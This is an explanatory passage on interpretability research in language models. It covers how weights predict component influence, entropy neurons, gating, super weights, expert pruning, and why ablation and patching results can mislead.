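Entropy neurons work this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Alessandro Stolfo, Ben Wu and colleagues) traces the mechanism to the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix hardly responds to about a dozen of the stream's 768 independent directions, so a vector along them barely changes any logit. Entropy neurons have unusually large write vectors that point almost entirely in these directions. The paper also reports entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

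To study the strongest such neuron in GPT-2 Small, the researchers capped its activation at its average. The results suggested that the neuron acts as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right but preventing very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It matters particularly in repeated text, where a model can predict the next token with high confidence. When the researchers repeated a 100-token passage and capped the neuron's activation during the second copy, the entropy of the predictions (how widely the model spreads its probability) fell by up to 70%.

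Vocabulary projection would miss these neurons, but other ways of analysing the weights can find them. Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of each last-layer neuron's write vector lay in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The neurons with the largest share in those directions were also the ones whose measured effects depended most on normalisation. An analyst can therefore use this share to identify likely entropy neurons from the weights alone.

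But weights alone can't confirm that the neuron has the expected effect. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing each normalisation step's variable scaling factor with a constant. This hurt performance only slightly, raising the largest model's loss by about 0.03 nats. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out by their weights before and after the change. Setting any of them to its average value raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons' effect, but only removing normalisation eliminated it.

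The same experiment measured the error that comes from treating the scaling factor as fixed, as analysts often do when they calculate an attention head's direct effect on a logit. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), while in the version without normalisation it was zero. However, removing normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate. The researchers tested it on whole residual streams, where it is known to work poorly, and concluded that other nonlinear steps probably cause most of its errors.

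### Causal reach

A common way to find a circuit from weights is to keep only the connections above some size and follow them to the output. These mechanisms explain why the resulting graph can miss components that matter. Causal reach is the set of components that change the output when altered. This set depends on the input text and the kind of alteration. Its definition also needs a minimum effect size, because normalisation gives nearly every component some tiny influence.

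In a gated neuron, a component with a weak connection can have a larger effect than one with a strong connection. Suppose the neuron's activation is Swish(g) × u, with g = 0 and u = 20. Component A has a gate link of 0.1 to the neuron, component B has an input link of 1, and each writes an amount of 1. A graph that keeps only links above 0.5 includes B and leaves out A. Yet removing A lowers the activation by 0.95, while removing B changes nothing, because Swish(0) is zero. If this neuron is their only route to the output and its activation affects the output, then only A has a causal effect on the output for this text.

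Many weak links can also add up. Suppose 80 components each raise g by 0.1, and g would be −4 without them. Together they bring g to 4, which raises the activation from −0.07 to 3.93 when u = 1. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove all 80 links. Removing the components one at a time would also understate their influence, because each removal lowers the activation by only about 0.11.

GPT-2 Small contains an example of a long path that a graph of strong edges could miss. Induction heads are attention heads that detect repeated text and predict that it will continue as before. Stolfo and colleagues effectively turned off one of these heads, in layer 5, by forcing it to attend only to the first token. This substantially lowered the average activation of the strongest entropy neuron, which is in the last layer. Turning off either of two other induction heads alone made little difference, but turning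 off one of them along with the first head lowered the neuron's activation further, almost to its level on text that doesn't repeat. The heads therefore influence every logit partly through a neuron that has almost no direct connection to any logit.

A graph of strong edges includes some influential components but misses others. It can also include connections that hardly matter, such as the one from "IN" to "utions" in the tiny model.

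### What gates do on real text

To see how the gates behave in a trained model, *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) recorded every neuron's values in OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and counted how often each of the four sign combinations of g and u occurred. Activations are positive when g and u have the same sign and negative when their signs differ.

Their examples include the "again" neuron described earlier, number 9634 in the last layer. On 67.7% of tokens, its g was positive and its u negative, so at least two thirds of its activations were negative. From the weights, one would expect most activations to be positive, because the neuron's two read vectors are very similar and g and u should therefore usually have the same sign.

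The prediction probably failed because residual streams aren't spread evenly in all directions. If they were, two read vectors with a cosine of 0.5 would produce opposite signs only a third of the time, and two with a cosine of 0.8 only a fifth of the time. Predicting how often the signs differ requires knowing which inputs the neuron receives as well as the angle between the read vectors.

The contexts described earlier, where "again" is a plausible next word, stood out only among tokens with g and u both negative, which made up 17.34% of the total. The neuron's activation on these tokens never exceeded 1.58, while its activations across all tokens ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. A search for the strongest activations would therefore have missed these contexts.

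These cases also show how much can pass through a nearly closed gate. Swish never falls below −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 with a negative g requires a u of at least 5.7 in absolute value. With u that large and g at 0, the gate link of 0.1 in the earlier example would change the activation by 0.3, still about four times as much as the input link did with g at −4. The amplification therefore doesn't depend on the extreme value of 20 invented for that example.

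This evidence comes from one neuron, and Gerstner and Schütze observed its activations without removing it or changing its weights. They also found that, across neurons, the cosine between w_in and w_out had a strong negative correlation with how often g was positive. So reading the weights can help predict how often gates open, even though it gave the wrong signs for this neuron.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that nearly closed gates matter. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied neurons whose input to the activation function (g in gated models) has a distribution unlike a bell curve. They took the top 1% of these neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, and set g to zero wherever it was negative, leaving positive values and all the weights unchanged. This changes each neuron's Swish(g) by at most 0.28.

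Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, doubled when the intervention covered 2% of neurons in Llama and Mistral, or 5% in Qwen. Changing a random 1% of neurons had much less effect than the 1% intervention. To match that intervention's increase in perplexity, the researchers had to make the same change to the least unusual 40% of neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

Kong and colleagues then tested whether the models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of many closely matched pairs. Accuracy dropped sharply when they changed the unusual 1%, but not in either control. On eight benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, however, Llama's average error rate rose less with the 1% intervention (about 4 percentage points) than with the larger control (about 11), though TruthfulQA was an exception. The loss of grammatical ability is therefore unlikely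 to simply reflect general damage to the model.

This is good evidence that models use the information in small negative gate outputs. It's less direct evidence about weak connections, because the intervention changed many neurons in every layer at once, and the researchers chose them by their activations rather than by the size of their weights. But an analyst who assumes that a neuron with a negative g is inactive would miss this influence.

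### Evidence that gating matters less

Gates don't always account for most of the difference in a gated MLP's output between texts. Vicidomini tested this with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ by one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In small models, a single direction in the residual stream partly separates the true statements from the false ones. The separation is clearest in the middle layers, after which MLPs help reduce it.

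Let s stand for the gate output, Swish(g). For one neuron, the difference in activation between a true and a false statement is exactly

(change in s) × (average u) + (average s) × (change in u).

If s = 2 and u = 3 for the true statement, and s = 1 and u = 5 for the false one, the activations are 6 and 5, a difference of 1. The gate term is 1 × 4 = 4 and the input term is 1.5 × (−2) = −3, which add up to this difference.

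To remove one kind of change at a time, Vicidomini then replaced either s or u at the last token with its average over the two statements, in the three layers after the clearest separation. The table shows how much this increased the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a false one along the chosen direction (0.5 for guessing).

| Model | Gate output held fixed | Input value held fixed |
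|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.040 | +0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.008 | +0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.028 | +0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.056 | +0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.045 | +0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.032 | +0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +0.113 | +0.103 |

In six of the seven models, holding u fixed restored at least twice as much of the separation as holding the gate output fixed. In TinyLlama, the two effects differed by less than the estimated sampling error of a single AUC. So most of the MLPs' interference with the truth signal came from changes in u rather than changes in which gates were open.

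This result measures how well one direction separates the statements, not what the models then predict. Holding the gate fixed before the Swish function instead of after it reversed the sign of the result. The experiment supports treating the gates as fixed when comparing two very similar texts, but the analyst still has to run the model to learn how open they are, because s multiplies every change in u even when s is the same for both statements.

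Other evidence comes from *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), which replaced one whole MLP at a time with the linear function that best fit its inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens. In GPT-2 Large, this raised perplexity by 0.38% to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer's MLP raised perplexity by 513%.

A small average increase in loss can hide large effects on particular tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear replacement raised the loss by a median of only 0.003 nats, but by at least 0.45 nats on the worst 5% of tokens. Balogh could not predict these cases from the token alone. A list of tokens that needed the full MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles was nearly useless for another set, with a correlation of 0.04. Context helped somewhat more, but even a classifier that used the MLP's whole input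 did only modestly better than chance. The errors also add up across layers. Replacing 12 middle layers at once, without retraining, raised perplexity by 246%.

These models have ungated MLPs, so the results provide little direct evidence about SwiGLU, which contains an extra multiplication. They do suggest that fixed connection strengths can be a good approximation of much of an MLP's computation on ordinary text. But Balogh fitted those strengths to recorded activations, so they already reflect how the neurons usually respond. Multiplying the stored weight matrices would generally give different strengths.

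## How well weights predict measured influence in larger models

Much of the evidence so far comes from a transformer with 2.9 million parameters or from a few neurons. Researchers can't test every connection in a model with billions of parameters, but they can delete half the weights at once, delete single weights or larger units that look important, or follow one known signal through the later layers. In these tests, weights predicted influence quite well under some conditions and not at all under others.

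### Pruning by weight size

Magnitude pruning, an old way to compress a network, removes the smallest weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, point out that it ignores how large each weight's input is. In large language models, a few input dimensions have values about 100 times the typical size.

Their method, Wanda, scores the weight from input j to output i as

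|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖,

where ‖X_j‖ is the norm of the input over a sample of text. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights of each output and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows the perplexity of several Llama models on Wikipedia text after each method removed half the weights (lower is better).

| Model | Unpruned | Pruned by weight size | Pruned by weight × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
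| LLaMA 13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA 30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.24 |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 |

Taking the inputs into account helped in every model, and it required very little text. Wanda's perplexity on the 7B model was 7.66 with a single sample sequence instead of the usual 128. But weight size alone worked much better in the larger models than in the smaller ones. In LLaMA 65B, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 67.0% to 62.7% with magnitude pruning and to 66.7% with Wanda.

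Magnitude pruning also did badly on the 7B model partly because it ranked all the weights in a matrix together, although they multiply inputs of very different sizes. When Sun and colleagues ranked each weight only against others that multiply the same input, the input's norm didn't affect the ranking, so Wanda and magnitude pruning removed exactly the same weights and both gave a perplexity of 8.86. Weight size was a reasonable guide within these groups, since ranking by it closed more than three quarters of the gap between magnitude pruning's original 17.29 and Wanda's 7.26 without using any text.

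### Single weights that a model depends on

Pruning results measure the combined effect of billions of deletions, which can hide the enormous influence of individual weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one such weight in Llama-7B, in the matrix that holds the write vectors of an early MLP. Setting it to zero raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on a set of standard tasks from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they kept it and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than it, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

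The super weight has this effect because it amplifies an activation that is already unusually large, formed by combining a neuron's gate value and input value. It writes the result to one dimension of the residual stream, where the huge value stays through all the later layers. Removing the super weight shrank this value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the huge value, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Deleting the weight also made common function words much more probable. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

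Sorting the weights by size would not have singled out this weight. To find it, the researchers ran the model on one prompt and looked for a spike in the activations entering the matrix and another in the values leaving it. The positions of the two spikes give the weight's column and row. This search relies on the product of weight and input, as Wanda does.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose to at least 3,500 in each. In five other models, they took the shortcut of picking the largest weights directly and zeroed the top two in the same type of matrix. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2%, and accuracy barely changed. The top weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, where deleting two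 super weights was catastrophic.

The study didn't use both methods on any model, so it doesn't show whether the second five models lack super weights or whether sorting by size missed them. It does show that one of a model's largest weights can have no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the spikes depend on the prompt, and in OLMo-1B the same nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts. An analyst therefore needs very little data to find these weights, but does have to run the model.

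A super weight's apparent importance also depends on how the output is measured. In OLMo-7B, the deletion raised perplexity about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

### Experts and their observed activity

Influence is similarly concentrated in mixture-of-experts models, but in larger units. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded each expert's largest output value while the model processed a sample of text. They counted an expert as a super expert if this value was in the top 0.5%, exceeded a tenth of the overall maximum, and occurred in a layer that helps create the persistent huge values described above.

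Only 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B met these conditions. Removing them raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86 and lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing random experts raised perplexity only to 8.71. In the much larger DeepSeek-R1, removing ten such experts reduced the average score on five reasoning and coding benchmarks from 75.6 to 1.8, although perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18.

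Su and colleagues chose these experts by their activity and did not test whether they could also be identified from their stored weights. They also found experts in the final layers that produce extreme values but are far less important, because those values don't contribute to the persistent extreme values. So a large activation, like a large weight, doesn't guarantee influence.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested this point with statistics that compression methods commonly use to decide which experts to remove. It audited three mixture-of-experts models: OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The statistics were how often the router selects an expert, how large the expert's activations are, how much those activations vary, and the average weight the router gives the expert when it is active. All four come from running the model on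 text, so the audit tests observed activity rather than static weights.

At each of 200 token positions per layer, they removed the active expert with the highest value of a statistic, restored it, and then removed the one with the lowest value. If the statistic indicates importance, the first removal should raise the loss more. They tested four statistics in five layers of each of three models, for 60 combinations. After correction for the number of tests, none showed a reliable difference. The average difference was always less than 0.23 of its standard deviation.

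As a positive control, to show that the method could detect an effect, they also ranked experts by the routing weight on the specific token. This gave a difference of 0.231 standard deviations in OLMoE's last layer, which they count as significant. But they dismissed a similar result in Qwen's last layer, where ranking experts by the variability of their activations gave a difference of 0.222. Their reason was that a second, rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.036. The same test gave 0.019 for the positive control, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. The difference for activation size was positive in 14 of the 15 layers they tested. There may be a weak relationship that 200 positions per layer are too few to establish.

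The audited models are also very redundant, so there is little influence for any statistic to predict. OLMoE uses eight experts per token. Removing seven of them in any one of the early or middle layers tested raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats. In the last layer, the average rose by 0.43 nats, with a large increase for a minority of tokens and almost no change for the median token. Engmann and colleagues argue that compression methods succeed in the earlier layers because almost any choice of experts to remove is harmless there.

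The audit doesn't contradict the existence of super experts. Both studies include DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but its two super experts are in layers 3 and 4, and the audit covered only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26. The audit also removed an expert at one token position at a time instead of from the whole text.

### Combining weights and activity for a whole layer

If neither weights nor activity is enough alone, a natural step is to combine them. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, did this for the gated MLPs in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They wanted to know how much each MLP amplifies a small random change in its input. Their estimate, in the notation of the previous section, is

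amplification ≈ F_out × (F_gate × M_gate + F_in × M_in).

Amplification here is the average factor by which the squared length of the change grows. Each F is a rescaled measure of the size of one of the layer's three weight matrices. M_gate is the average of (Swish′(g) × u)² over the neurons, and M_in is the average of Swish(g)². The multipliers being squared determine how strongly a gated neuron responds to its gate link and its input link, respectively.

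An invented example shows why the estimate needs both the F and M values. Suppose all three F values are 2. If M_gate is 0.1 and M_in is 0.05, the amplification is 2 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6, so the change shrinks. If M_gate is 0.3 and M_in is 0.4, the amplification is 2 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 2.8, so the change grows even though the weights are the same.

The real model had a milder version of this problem. The weight norms were above 1 in every layer, which suggests amplification throughout, but the measured average was below 1 in the first few layers. The combined estimate followed the measured values across the model, with its largest errors in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens inflated the measured average. Jaca and colleagues found qualitatively the same behaviour in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

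The formula treats the neurons in a layer as if their weight vectors were about equally long and unrelated to one another. This drastic simplification seems acceptable for an average over random changes, but it would be a poor assumption for a particular component, because that component's influence depends on which neurons its write vector lines up with.

### Tracing a truth signal through four chat models

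Ahmad and colleagues tested alignment between particular components in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used the weights to list units whose outputs correspond to words about truth and falsity, then measured each unit's effect on the model's true-or-false answer. Of the 97 units they tested across the four models, 67 were MLP neurons, and the rest were single output channels of attention heads or singular vectors of heads and MLPs.

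The word lists left many candidates. The scan marked 6,310 units in Qwen alone. The researchers first noticed the most influential neurons in the models' activations, as the places where true and false statements differed most sharply, and the scan later recovered them.

Each test used a pair of statements that differed only in the fact asserted, such as one naming the right city and one naming a wrong city. Each model had between 478 and 598 pairs, all of which it had judged correctly. The researchers measured each verdict by its margin, the average logit of the correct verdict words minus that of the incorrect ones, and added the margins for the two statements. They call the one or two neurons with the largest supporting effect the core. The table shows the effect of giving the core the activation it has on the other statement in the pair.

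| Model | Neurons in the core | Margin before | Margin after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Ahmad and colleagues say the core carries more than half of the total effect. That share depends on how one counts, because the swap reverses the core's signal instead of just removing it. Swapping every activation in Llama would take the margin from 7.78 to −7.78, and the core accounts for only about a quarter of that change, though that is still a large share for one neuron. All four models still gave the right verdict on average after the core was swapped.

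In layer 22 of Qwen, one neuron in the core promotes "true" and suppresses "false", and another neuron does the reverse. From their word lists alone, they look like two halves of the same mechanism. But the second neuron had an effect of only −0.03 on each kind of statement, where the negative sign means that it slightly opposed the correct verdict.

A neuron in Qwen's last layer had a much larger opposing effect, −2.86 on true statements and −2.88 on false ones. Its write vector suppresses "false", evidently more strongly when the statement is false, though one might expect this suppression to help on true statements.

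### The dose axis

To find out how the other units depend on the core, the researchers changed the core's activation by controlled amounts. Let a be its activation on the current statement, a′ its activation on the opposite one, and m the midpoint between them. They set the activation to

m + (λ/2) × (a − a′),

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the core is unchanged, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the opposite statement's value.

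Ordinary ablations also correspond to values of λ. Suppose a is 6 and a′ is 2, so m is 4. Setting the activation to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which reverses the signal and overshoots a′. Replacing the activation with a dataset average of 5 corresponds to λ = 0.5, which removes only half of the signal. The dose also varies between pairs of statements. In these experiments, replacing the activation with the average produced doses of up to 5.1 in absolute value.

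At each dose, the researchers took one of the other units, r, and replaced its activation with the value it has on the opposite statement, with the core's activation mirrored around the midpoint. The resulting fall in the margin is the unit's effect, E. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they found that E follows roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the unit, and in which direction. The constant, own, is the part of the unit's effect that doesn't depend on the core.

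For the opposing neuron in Qwen's last layer, the effect on true statements went from −2.86 at λ = 1 to −0.50 at λ = −1. A line through these two points has slope γ = −1.18 and intercept own = −1.68. The neuron pushes against the verdict, but less so as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope relays. They argue that counterweights account for much of what looks like self-repair after an ablation.

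Of the 97 units, 81 could receive the core's output, and 68 of those (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the effects at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical prediction error was 9% of the unit's range. Because the test doses lie between the fitted ones, the test shows that the response is smooth but can't rule out a slight curve. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

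### Predicting the slope from the weights

Ahmad and colleagues then asked whether the weights could have predicted these slopes. For each of the 81 units, they computed the cosine between the core's write vector and each vector the unit uses to read the residual stream, and kept the largest absolute value. They expressed this value in standard deviations above the average for 2,000 randomly drawn units in the same layer. Computing this wiring score does not require running the model on any text.

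The score ranked the units well by the size of γ. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.56 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen. Pooled over all 81 units, it was 0.73. These correlations are probably the best evidence from models of this size that stored weights can predict the result of an intervention.

The prediction is still limited. The score ranks units but doesn't give the value of γ, and it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also covers only the direct path by which a unit reads what the core wrote, leaving out any influence through attention patterns. An analyst must already know the core, which in this study required activations and interventions. The 81 units all write recognisable words about truth, so the correlation might differ for ordinary neurons.

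A high score is also not evidence of influence if the unit comes too early to receive the signal. The neuron in layer 22 of Qwen that promotes "false" scored 14 standard deviations above average, among the highest in the study. But it is in the same layer as one of the core neurons and in an earlier layer than the other, so it can't receive output from either. An analyst can exclude such cases by checking the layer order.

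The score tracked each unit's effect in the unaltered model about as closely as it tracked γ, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.86. The two are hard to separate because the effect in the unaltered model is own + γ. The weights therefore predict how strongly a unit is involved in the verdict, but the study can't establish that they predict the slope in particular.

### When the prediction is good

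Weights predict influence only if the path is direct and the analyst picks the right one. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 Small with the John and Mary task, using two name-copying heads as the core. They compared the core's output weights with the query, key and value weights of ten later heads. The query comparison had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of γ, while the key and value comparisons had correlations of about −0.25. This makes sense if the core's output helps determine where the later heads attend. A score based on the value path, like the one that worked in the chat models, would not have been a useful predictor here.

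That result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Merullo and colleagues that composition scores in GPT-2 Small didn't reliably pick out interacting heads, because ranking ten heads against a known source is much easier than searching a whole model for connections. Ten heads are also a small sample, and the researchers learned which of the three comparisons to trust by checking them against the interventions.

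It also matters whether the basis matches the way the model represents the signal. In the chat models, a neuron's write vector was a useful starting point because one or two neurons carried so much of the verdict. In models with two core neurons, changing both moved the later units more than changing either alone. If hundreds of neurons had shared the signal, no single write vector could have represented it.

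Even with the right path and basis, a weight's effect depends on its input. This is why the super weight matters more than thousands of other weights, some of them larger. It is also why weight size became a much better guide to pruning once researchers compared only weights with the same input.

The sign of a neuron's influence is harder to predict than its rank, because a gated neuron's response to the same signal can change direction from one text to the next. A cosine between stored vectors can suggest that a neuron is strongly connected to a signal, but only running the model shows whether the neuron supports or opposes the verdict on a given set of texts.

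## When ablation and patching mislead

Ablation and patching can also mislead. When removing a component with large, well-aligned weights changes nothing, the weights may overstate its influence, or other components may have compensated for its removal. When patching a component with unremarkable weights flips the answer, the weights may understate its influence, or the patch may have acted through a route the model doesn't normally use.

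### Backups that hide a component's role

In an early case from 2022, researchers removed the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy "Mary" in the John and Mary task. The model still ranked "Mary" above "John" because other heads took over the copying. A year later, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole attention layers of Chinchilla and named it the Hydra effect.

In one example, replacing the output of the attention in layer 18 with its output on other prompts caused the attention in layer 20 to raise the logit of the predicted token more than it had in the intact model. The other attention layers barely changed. Many of the MLPs also had less effect on this logit, including some that normally lower it. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and would be an obvious explanation for why backups develop.

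*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this redistribution in GPT-2 Small by zeroing the outputs of its three main name-copying heads. The table shows how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

| | Intact model | Three main heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
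| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Final difference between the logits | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The rows for heads don't add up to the last one because other parts of the model also contribute.)

The ablation lowers the final difference by only 0.28, about a ninth of what the three heads contribute directly. An analyst who saw only that result might conclude that the heads matter less than their weights suggest. The known backup heads restored 1.11 of the lost 2.52, and the other 133 heads restored slightly more, 1.17. Much of the repair may therefore come from heads that normally oppose the right answer and oppose it less after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues explain much of what looks like self-repair this way.

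A perfect backup is invisible to ordinary tests. Suppose the output contains the term

q + (1 − q) × a,

where q is 1 while the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and a is the backup's activation, which is 1. The intact model gives 1 + 0 = 1. Removing the backup leaves 1, and removing the main heads also leaves 0 + 1 = 1. Only removing both brings the term down to 0. The slope with respect to a is 1 − q, which is zero in the intact model, so attribution patching misses the backup too. Gong and colleagues use this construction to prove that a perfect backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and its ablation effect, as long as one measures them in the intact model.

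Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each component twice:

1. Remove each candidate from the intact model and measure the change in the logits.
2. Remove the main heads together, and treat the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. Remove each candidate as well, and measure the change from that baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second. A high score means that the candidate matters more once the main heads are gone.

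The size of a change is its probability-weighted variance across tokens, which Turner and colleagues halve to get effectiveness. Scoring all 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 Small takes 283 runs over the prompts, or about six seconds on one GPU.

Co-ablation scored a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation and 67% for the best gradient-based score computed only on the intact model. When the researchers also computed that gradient-based score without the main heads and took the difference, it did about as well as co-ablation, so most of the gain comes from comparing the model with and without the main heads. Only four of the eight heads that co-ablation ranked highest were known backups, but some of the other four may also take part in the repair. When the researchers removed the main heads and froze these eight at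 their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond, the difference between the logits fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the known backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average.

The method requires identifying the main heads in advance, and it is less reliable elsewhere. Gong and colleagues ran twelve tests on four kinds of heads in GPT-2 Small, comparing the score with how much repair each head did. The relationship was positive in eleven tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

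### Removing one unit of many

A component can also look unimportant because many others always write the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes such a case in a transformer with 125 million parameters. Part of each MLP consists of units that compute logical combinations such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates common function tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as names.

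Removing this unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin then took the layer's entire output and removed the direction that represents the distinction, which deletes every unit's contribution to that direction at once. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

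Both results can be right. The model relies on the feature but doesn't need this unit, because other units carry the same feature. An analyst could therefore use the unit's weights to identify a feature the model relies on, but not to show that the model relies on this unit.

But the ratios probably overstate the contrast. A layer's output tends to vary little along a random direction, so removing one deletes very little information. A harder test would compare the feature with other directions along which the output varies equally. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to standard transformers, because the model's MLPs are unusual.

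### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can give opposite answers even without self-repair. Khemais (2026) shows this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, using a simplified model whose decision depends on the sign of a score. The score is a constant plus one term, β × α, for each component, where α is the component's activation on the current prompt and β is how much its write vector changes the score per unit of activation. An analyst can calculate β from the weights, as in vocabulary projection.

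Let δ be the component's activation on prompt A minus its activation on prompt B. While the model processes B,

- patching in the activation from A changes the score by βδ
- ablating the component changes the score by −βα, where α is its activation on B.

Neither quantity limits the other. Khemais constructs an example in which every component has β = 1 and an activation of 1 on A and −0.5 on B. With three components and a constant of 0.5, the score is 3.5 on A and −1 on B. The table shows what happens to the score on B.

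| Intervention | Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one component | +1.5 | 0.5 | Flips |
| Ablate one component | +0.5 | −0.5 | Stays |
| Ablate all three | +1.5 | 0.5 | Flips |

Each component looks sufficient to determine the answer when patched but dispensable when ablated alone. The weight reading, β = 1, is correct throughout, so the disagreement is not evidence against it.

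Conversely, if a component with β = 1 has an activation of 5 on both prompts, patching it doesn't change the score, but ablating it lowers the score by 5. This can happen when a component signals that the answer should be a country and both prompts ask for one.

Patching and ablation differ in the example because patching substitutes the value from another prompt, while ablation substitutes zero. An ablation that took its replacement from prompt A would give the same result as the patch. Khemais presents the contrast as one between changing activations and editing weights, but the paper also proves that, for a single component, deleting a direction from its output weights has exactly the same effect as deleting that direction from its output during the run.

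The effects of real components don't simply add up. Removing an attention head, for instance, also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. In small transformers that Khemais trained on an artificial task, the simple model predicted the effects of edits less well when such interactions were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 edits. After the first 14 edits, there seemed to be a clean threshold of interaction size below which the simple model works, but it disappeared when Khemais tested the other 25.

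### Interaction with the rest of the model

An interaction of this kind is part of many patching results. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define it as the gap between the two directions of patching:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect.

Noising measures how much the output drops when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and denoising measures how much it rises when the rest is in its state for the second prompt. The difference between the two therefore shows how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

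Suppose the component contributes M and the rest of the model contributes B, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the second one.

| Output | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M × B | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| The larger of M and B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The second row resembles a gated neuron, and the third resembles a component with a backup.

The interaction is zero if switching prompts leaves either the component or the rest of the model unchanged. It is also zero if the two effects add, as they do when everything after the component is linear. Otherwise, its size is at most the change in the component times the change in the rest of the model times the curvature of the computation after the component. Patching between very similar prompts therefore keeps it small.

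In the John and Mary task, how well noising and denoising agreed depended on the choice of second prompt. When it only swapped the names, the two methods ranked GPT-2 Small's heads similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When it contained three different names instead of a repeated one, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was only 0.15.

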